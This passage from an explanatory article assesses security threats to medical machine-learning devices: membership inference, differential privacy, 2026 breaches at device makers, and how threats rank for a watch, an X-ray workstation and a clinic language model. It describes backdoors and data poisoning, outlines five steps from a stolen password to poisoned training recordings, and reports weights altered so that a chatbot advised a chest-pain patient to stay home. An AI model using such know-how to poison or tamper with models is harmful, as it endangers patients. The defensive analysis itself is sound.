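The paper's headline result, the 0.91 in the last row (0.907 before rounding), comes from a network that was right on only 19% of new images, when guessing would give 10%. The network had memorised its training data and learned almost nothing else, so no manufacturer would ship it. The result was 0.62 for the handwritten-digit network, the only one in the table that was more than 90% accurate on new images. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers trained that network on 5,000 images instead of 2,000.

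Even the strongest result would identify few people with confidence. The attack found about 20% of members, the people whose data was used in training, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 are members. The attack would flag about 2 of the 10 members and about 10 of the 990 non-members, so most of the people it flagged would be non-members. On handwritten digits, it found only 1.4% of members at the same false-positive rate, hardly better than chance.

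The attacker also needs a lot, including physical access to the device, a second device of the same type, the network's design, similar training data and the person's own record with its correct label. The experiments covered only images, and Sanjaya and Mishra leave other kinds of data, such as heart signals, for future work. For now, the study is better evidence that power use reveals this information than that the leak puts patients at risk.

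### Why giving only a label is not enough

Giving only a label is still a sensible default for a watch, because it adds no overhead and the wearer has little use for a probability. In the table, it reduced the attack's AUROC on digits from 0.66 to 0.53. It also meant more work for the attacker, who trained 256 comparison models to attack using labels, compared with four using probabilities.

But attacks that see only the label can still reach an AUROC of up to 0.90 against a badly overfitted model. In *Breaking TinyML*, the attacker needed only labels to copy the network. Power measurements also still work, because hiding the confidence scores doesn't change the calculations that produce them. Hiding the scores also has a clinical drawback in a hospital, where a radiologist may reasonably want to know whether the software's confidence in a collapsed lung was 51% or 99%.

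The easiest defence against membership inference is to reduce overfitting, which, unlike most security measures, also improves the product. As the number of training digits rose from 200 to 5,000, accuracy on new images rose from 70.4% to 94.9%, and the AUROC of the power attack fell from 0.79 to 0.57. A developer of a medical model may not have 25 times as much data, but can stop training earlier or choose a smaller network.

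### What trusted execution and differential privacy cost

Measurements by Kiri and colleagues showed that trusted execution can add little running time on a small chip. Secure memory is scarce, however, and if a developer runs only a model's sensitive layers in the secure area, each switch between the secure and normal areas adds delay. Isolation also doesn't stop physical measurements, because the chip still performs the same calculations and its power use still varies.

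Differential privacy protects the people in the training data instead of the model. It limits how much any one person can affect the result of training. For any possible outcome,

probability with the person's data ≤ e^b × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. If b is 1, including a person can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely.

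The guarantee covers everything an attacker could learn from the finished model, including its power use. It also limits membership inference directly, because the share of members found can't exceed e^b times the share of outsiders wrongly accused. With a budget of 1 and 1% of outsiders accused, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members. The strongest power attack found about 20%. (Practical methods usually allow a small extra chance of failure.)

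Developers achieve this by limiting each person's influence on the weights and adding random noise during training. This adds no computation on the device, but it makes the model less accurate. Suppose a developer publishes the average of a measurement between 0 and 1 with a privacy budget of 1. The noise must be about 1 divided by the number of patients, which is 0.01 for 100 patients and 0.0001 for 10,000. Training a network uses thousands of such averages. They must share the budget, so each one needs more noise, which can overwhelm the signal in a small medical dataset.

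Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise a survey in which Liu and others rate methods based on added noise, including differential privacy, as weak but needing few resources, and encryption as strong but needing many. The strength of differential privacy depends on the privacy budget, b. If b is 8, e^b is almost 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out an attack that finds every member. A manufacturer that advertises differential privacy should therefore state the privacy budget it uses.

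Accuracy may also fall more for some patients than for others. Limiting each person's influence has the greatest effect on patients who differ from the rest, such as the few young women in a heart dataset, because the model has few examples of them to learn from. A developer who uses differential privacy should measure sensitivity separately for these groups, since the average across all patients could hide a larger loss in a small group.

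## Which threats matter most in practice

A manufacturer can't afford every defence. Adversarial training costs accuracy, signed proofs use battery power, and checking training images takes staff time. How much a threat matters, and so which defences should come first, depends on:

- the access an attacker needs, such as a password, a contributor's account or the device itself
- the number of patients one successful attack can affect
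- persistence, or how long the damage continues if nobody intervenes
- how hard the attack is to detect
- how badly it can harm a patient
- whether anyone has carried it out in the field, outside a laboratory

A quiet fault can do more harm than a dramatic one because it lasts longer. Suppose a radiology department takes 200 films a day, two of which show a collapsed lung. If ransomware stops the triage software for five days, 10 patients lose their place at the top of the reading list. If a poisoned model misses an extra 10% of collapsed lungs for 200 days, the number is

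2 × 10% × 200 = 40

The poisoned model does four times as much harm, so the outage is the bigger risk only if it is more than four times as likely. This leaves out the scanners and patient records that ransomware would probably make unavailable as well. A backdoor with a trigger might affect only the three patients whose films the attacker marked. The likelihood of each attack is the hardest part of the comparison to estimate.

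### What attackers have done

As of October 2026, no one is publicly known to have poisoned a clinical model or tampered with one in use on patients. Attackers have put malicious model files on Hugging Face, but the reported files contained ordinary malware, not code designed to make a model give false medical answers. Abtahi and colleagues list their fake-patient scheme as having no precedent. They base their scenario of a poisoned commercial model partly on SolarWinds, a 2020 attack in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software.

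Conventional security problems are well documented. In January 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that some companies resell under other names. CISA found that the monitor's software sent patient data to a fixed internet address and could download and run unverified files from it. CISA called this a backdoor, but researchers at the security company Claroty thought careless design was more likely, partly because the address appeared in product manuals. The FDA said at the time that it knew of no related injuries or deaths. Whether or not the flaw was intentional, anyone who controlled that address could have replaced software on the monitors, including any machine learning model stored on them.

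Attacks on medical device makers used to be rare but became common in 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. DHI's *Medtech breaches keep hitting corporate IT, not devices* (2026) counts seven medical technology companies that disclosed attacks in the first half of the year. None of the attacks involved a compromised device.

The attack on Stryker, which makes surgical and hospital equipment, began causing disruption on 11 March. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* gives an unnamed source's account of the attack. The attackers took over an administrator's account for Intune, a Microsoft service for managing company computers, and used it to create an account with wider powers. They then erased almost 80,000 devices within hours. A group called Handala claimed to have erased over 200,000 devices and stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators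 found no evidence that data had left the company.

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) state that the attack affected none of the company's products. However, it delayed shipping, which forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that required implants made for individual patients. Stryker initially said it had found no malware, but reported on 23 March that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity.

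Intruders had access to corporate systems at Medtronic, whose products include pacemakers and insulin pumps, from 13 to 19 April, according to Hughes in *Medtronic notifies impacted patients of data breach tied to April hack*. The breach affected more than 297,000 people in Texas alone, and the exposed data could include Social Security numbers and health information. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken nine million records, a figure Medtronic has not confirmed. Medtronic says its corporate networks are physically and logically separate from those that support its products and manufacturing, according to IDM's *Medical Device Giant Medtronic Hit by Data Breach*.

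The closest match to the heart-rhythm watch is the breach at iRhythm, maker of a chest patch that records the heartbeat. iRhythm (2026) reports that intruders downloaded patients' names, contact details, insurance numbers and device serial numbers between 3 and 8 June. It found no effect on its medical devices or clinical systems. *Hundreds of thousands impacted by data breach at biosensor firm iRhythm* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders got in by deceiving someone and that the data were in business applications hosted by other companies. The first notices from two states covered about 368,000 people. The HIPAA Journal's *iRhythm Data Breach Affects 8.2 Million Individuals* later gave a total 22 times as large. The company noticed the theft within days, but it took about four months for the public to learn how many people were affected.

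The attacks continued after the first half of the year. In August, *Boston Scientific's ordering, shipping disrupted in cyberattack* (Zipp, 2026) reported that an attack had affected the device manufacturer's operations worldwide.

These cases show that attackers reach device makers' offices much more often than anyone has been seen to reach a model. But seven cases can't show that devices are safe. If 35% of such intrusions reached a device, the chance that seven in a row would not is

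(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 5%

so the record is compatible with a share as high as about a third. The companies also had different aims from someone looking for a poisoned model. A company can correctly report that its products work normally without having tested them for a trigger.

### What hospitals and practitioners report

Hospitals report more problems with devices than manufacturers do. In a survey by RunSafe Security, 24% of 551 respondents in the United States, Britain and Germany said attacks had affected medical devices at their organisations. Among those organisations, 80% reported a moderate or significant effect on patient care. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* gives delayed imaging and postponed procedures as examples.

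RunSafe sells security tools for embedded software, so it benefits if hospitals worry about their devices. Its main result is also worded broadly. MedTech Dive (2026) describes the 24% as organisations that experienced cyberattacks or had device vulnerabilities exploited, which could include anything from a virus on a scanner's computer to a deliberate attack on a monitor. TechTarget explains that the respondents took part in buying devices, and they may not have investigated the incidents themselves. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* puts the share who had to isolate devices after a network intrusion at 41%, well above 24%. Both figures could be right if hospitals often disconnect devices as a precaution.

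HealthExec's *Race tightens between cybersecurity pros in healthcare and cyber bad guys everywhere* reports a rise from 22% in 2025 to 24% in 2026. With 551 respondents, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points even if the sample was random, so the two-point rise could be due to chance.

Press reports disagree on the survey's figures for old equipment. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 44% of respondents used devices with known, unpatched flaws and 28% used devices that the manufacturer no longer supported. TechTarget gives 44% as the share using unsupported devices, which can't be right if only 28% used any.

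More than half of the survey respondents used AI-enabled medical systems, and 80% had moderate or high concern about their security. The 80% figure measures only concern, and the published headline figures don't separate attacks on models from attacks on other software, so they can't show how often anyone has altered a medical model.

Academic surveys cover machine learning more directly, though they don't focus on hospitals. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems and which kinds worried them. Those who already knew about machine learning security judged the threats differently from those who didn't. Counts based on practitioners' reports therefore depend partly on whether they know what to look for.

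A later survey of 271 practitioners by the same group, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), compared the assumptions in attack research with how companies use AI. It found that each of the six most-studied kinds of attack could apply to real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that a real one would rarely have. Laboratory success rates therefore probably overstate what an outsider could achieve.

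### Two readings of the missing incidents

People who think ordinary intrusion is the real danger can point to attackers' motives as well as the incident record. Daniel Bardenstein, who runs the security company Manifest Cyber, told DHI that "the everyday reality is hacking the company that makes the pacemaker". Jamie Singer of FTI Consulting told DHI that most attacks she has seen on medical technology companies involve data theft and extortion. An attacker who wants a ransom needs the victim to know about the attack. A hidden backdoor that makes a watch miss a few cases of atrial fibrillation earns the attacker nothing, and building it requires an understanding of machine learning.

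The argument from motive doesn't require anyone to detect poisoned models, so it is stronger than the argument from silence. But it relies on future attackers wanting what past ones wanted. It applies well to criminals, but much less well to a disgruntled employee or a government that wants to harm one patient. Singer also expects some governments to aim for disruption itself.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that successful poisoning attacks would go uncounted, because if a poisoned model missed disease more often in one group of patients, the pattern would look like the unequal care hospitals already know about.

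An experiment with doctors gives this view some support. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received written cases from neurological intensive care along with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and on a ward a doctor can examine the patient or ask a colleague. The researchers also tested only whether one doctor would notice something wrong in a few cases, and a hospital that compares thousands of results has a better chance of noticing it.

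The disagreement is partly about how much the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a probability *p* that a clinical model somewhere has been successfully poisoned. If it has, there is a probability *d* that the public would know by now. After hearing of no cases, the probability should be

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

| Initial probability | Chance the public would know | Probability after no reports |
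|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.4% |

The percentages are only for illustration. The lack of known cases is reassuring if attacks would probably be discovered, but it barely changes the probability that attacks have happened if discovery is unlikely. It never raises that probability. Abtahi and colleagues can therefore show that the lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, but they can't use it as evidence that attacks have happened. They can't use the errors themselves either, because biased and badly labelled data would produce the same errors.

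The lack of reported cases is also better evidence about some attacks than others. Users would soon complain about a model reduced to guessing, so the lack of such reports probably means that these attacks are rare. But a backdoor that one attacker used on three patients could easily have escaped notice.

Newer evidence weakens the case for one of the attack routes that Abtahi and colleagues describe. Their radiology scenario assumes that a hospital continually retrains its model on new images, so a technician can repeatedly add poisoned ones. In October 2026, Abtahi told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI-based medical devices are locked after approval and don't learn from new data (*Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*). Locking makes poisoning harder, because an attacker would have to get the images into the manufacturer's next training set. It also makes any existing backdoor last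 longer, because the backdoor stays in the model until the manufacturer releases another version.

Better monitoring would make the lack of reported attacks more informative, though less so for attacks with rare triggers. Newsbeast describes AEGIS, a framework from Abtahi's institute that either approves a new model version, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm monitors the version in use.

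Tampering is much easier to investigate than poisoning. Hospitals could hash the model files on 1,000 randomly chosen workstations and compare the hashes with the manufacturers' records, a kind of check that doesn't exist for poisoning. If every file matched, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of workstations had an altered file.

On balance, ordinary intrusion is far more likely than the other dangers, and the main reason to think so is the argument from attackers' motives. The lack of known incidents adds little support for this conclusion when it comes to targeted backdoors.

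### How an ordinary intrusion can reach a model

The two kinds of attack are less separate than the dispute suggests, because an intruder who steals records today could alter a model with the same access. At Stryker, the attackers reportedly controlled a service that can normally install software and run scripts as well as erase devices. They chose to erase. If a manufacturer used such a service to manage the computer on which it trains its watch classifier, an intruder could instead proceed as follows:

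1. Deceive an employee into giving away a password.
2. Use the account to gain control of the computer-management service.
3. Install a program on the training computer that adds 400 poisoned pulse recordings to the dataset.
4. Delete the program and leave.
5. Wait for the manufacturer to train, test and sign the next version.

The intruders at Medtronic and iRhythm had access for about five or six days, which would be long enough for the first four steps if nothing else stopped them. Step five does not require access, because the poisoned recordings stay in the dataset. If the company makes a backup after step three and uses it to recover from the intrusion, it restores the poisoned recordings too. It should compare the restored dataset's hash with one recorded before the intruders arrived.

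Separate networks, such as those Medtronic describes, interrupt this sequence between steps two and three. A rule that two people must approve any addition to the training data does the same. An offline signing key stops an intruder from sending out a false model directly, but it doesn't stop this attack.

An attacker could also use stolen patient names, email addresses and device serial numbers to email patients that their particular patch needs an urgent update, with a link to a malicious phone app. The patch would reject unsigned firmware if its maker had built in that check, but the phone might still accept the app. There is no sign that anyone has used iRhythm's data this way.

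An intruder inside a company could extort it without altering anything, by claiming to have changed 300 training images and demanding money to identify them. If the manufacturer had a signed record of every image, it could test the claim within a day. Otherwise, it might have to withdraw the product. This case is hypothetical, but such extortion would give criminals a financial reason to take an interest in models, and the argument from motive assumes they have none.

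The security company Eclypsium has demonstrated a more direct way to change a model through network access. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the company's engineers altered a model's weights in memory through a chip that helps run data-centre servers. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but it required access to the right network and worked only with certain security settings off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, said that strong memory protections can block it. The demonstration was on servers, not small devices, so moving a medical model to the cloud doesn't remove the danger of tampering.

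Most routes to a model begin with ordinary access, so protecting passwords, separating networks and watching administrator accounts helps whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters more when deciding how much to spend on measures that protect only models, such as searching for triggers.

### What cheaper hacking changes

In the Forescout experiment, searching networking software with AI models cost roughly $18 to $35 per new flaw, excluding staff time. Scripps News notes that AI agents can also supply much of the technical knowledge that Eclypsium's attack requires.

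This probably matters most for targets that were once too small or obscure to be worth an expert's time, such as a discontinued monitor or a single hospital's imaging software. It would have made less difference at iRhythm, where intruders deceived a person, or at Stryker, where attackers reportedly used an administrator's account. AI can help with deception too, but attackers could already buy stolen passwords cheaply.

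An attacker who has gained access must still choose a useful wrong answer for the model to give, get any trigger into the right patient's recording, and have some reason to prefer this to stealing data. If hacking becomes easier, all intrusions become more likely, including attacks on models, but attackers still have the same reasons to prefer extortion.

### The threats compared

The table applies the criteria to each threat. The entries are judgements based on the evidence for each attack, and they assume no special defences.

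| Threat | Access needed | Patients affected by one success | Persistence | Detection | Worst likely harm | Evidence from medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intrusion | A password or software flaw | Up to millions | Days to months; stolen data stay stolen | Easy for an outage, harder for theft | Delayed care, loss of privacy | Many real cases |
| Poisoned training data | A way to add or change examples | Every user of the version, or only those who meet the trigger | Until clean retraining | Very hard with a trigger | Missed diagnosis | Experiments |
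| Poisoned federated updates | Control of one participating site | As above | Until clean retraining | Very hard with a trigger | Missed diagnosis | Experiments |
| Backdoor activated by compression | Supplying the model or the compression tool | Everyone who uses the compressed file | Until someone replaces the file | Moderate without a trigger, very hard with one | Missed diagnosis or wrong advice | None; experiments on other models |
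| Altered model | Write access to one device or to the update system | One device's patients, or all of them | Until someone reinstalls the model | Easy with a trusted hash | Missed diagnosis or wrong advice | Altered copies of medical apps |
| Altered input | The sensor, its connection or the image archive | Usually one | As long as access lasts | Hard without a second measurement | Insulin overdose | Experiments and simulations |
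| Copied model | A device, or many answers from it | None directly | Permanent | Hard | Help with other attacks | Researchers extracted models from medical apps |
| Membership inference | Answers or power measurements, plus the person's record | People in the training data | Permanent | Hard | Exposed diagnosis | Experiments, none on a device in medical use |

Adding up scores across the columns would suggest false precision, because some threats are severe for one patient while others are mild but affect millions. The ranking of threats also depends on the device.

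| Rank | Heart-rhythm watch | X-ray triage workstation | Clinic language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion at the manufacturer or its suppliers | Intrusion or outage at the hospital | Harmful model file |
| 2 | False or altered update | Altered model or surrounding software | Theft of the laptop, or malware on it |
| 3 | Poisoned training data | Poisoned data or a backdoored starting network | False claims in the original training text |
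| 4 | Altered pulse signal | Altered images | Misleading text in the pasted notes |
| 5 | Copied model or membership inference | Copied model or membership inference | Membership inference |

#### The watch

Intrusion at the manufacturer ranks first because it has already happened to a maker of similar devices and affected millions of patients. Most of the harm so far has been to privacy, so someone who cares only about wrong diagnoses could reasonably rank a false update first.

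Suppose a million people wear the watch and 2% of them have atrial fibrillation. If the feature works as well as in Samsung's study, it would alert about 13,600 of these 20,000 people. A false update could suppress all of those alerts, while tampering with one watch by hand would affect one wearer. To install a false update, an attacker would need the signing key or a way around the checks on the watch, so this threat ranks below intrusion if the key is kept offline. If the key is on an ordinary office computer, the two threats are almost the same.

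Poisoned data could affect as many wearers, but the attacker would need either a trigger in the pulse signal or enough false labels to change the model's answers on ordinary signals. Compression hardly affects the ranking because the manufacturer trains and compresses its own model. Altered signals rank low for the watch but would rank higher for a glucose sensor that controls insulin, where one altered reading could cause serious harm within hours. An unprotected Bluetooth connection would be the first thing to fix on that sensor.

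#### The X-ray workstation

An outage at the hospital is the most likely event and would disrupt far more than triage. Tampering with the model comes second because workstations are left unlocked, patches are slow to arrive, and an intruder could change the image-processing code as easily as the weights. Data poisoning comes third because the attacker must get access to the manufacturer's dataset and then wait for a new version of the model.

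This ranking assumes that a radiologist still reads every film. If the hospital began to send home patients whose films the model classified as normal, missing a collapsed lung would do more than delay care. Unnoticed faults would then matter much more, and poisoning could rank first even if an outage remained many times as likely. The ranking also depends on how the manufacturer trains the model. If 20 hospitals train it together and the server accepts each update without clipping it or comparing it with the others, a poisoned update from one compromised hospital should rank second.

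#### The clinic's language model

The usual order of threats is reversed for the clinic. Its laptop works offline, so few remote attackers can reach it, but its model file comes from strangers. An attacker who doesn't know the clinic exists can still put harmful behaviour into that file, such as a false fact, a backdoor that compression activates, or a preference for one company's drug.

If a false fact concerns a drug that appears in one letter in 100, and the clinic writes 30 letters a day, the model would produce a wrong draft about once every three days. The doctor's signature is the main protection, and the experiment with 225 physicians suggests it may be weak.

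This ranking rests on the least evidence, because nobody has reported a harmful medical model of this kind outside research. It also holds only if the clinic encrypts the laptop's disk and keeps the machine offline. If staff also use the laptop for email, or the disk is unencrypted, theft and malware should come first. The clinic can reduce both risks cheaply by encrypting the disk and installing only a file that a health service or another trusted group has tested and hashed.
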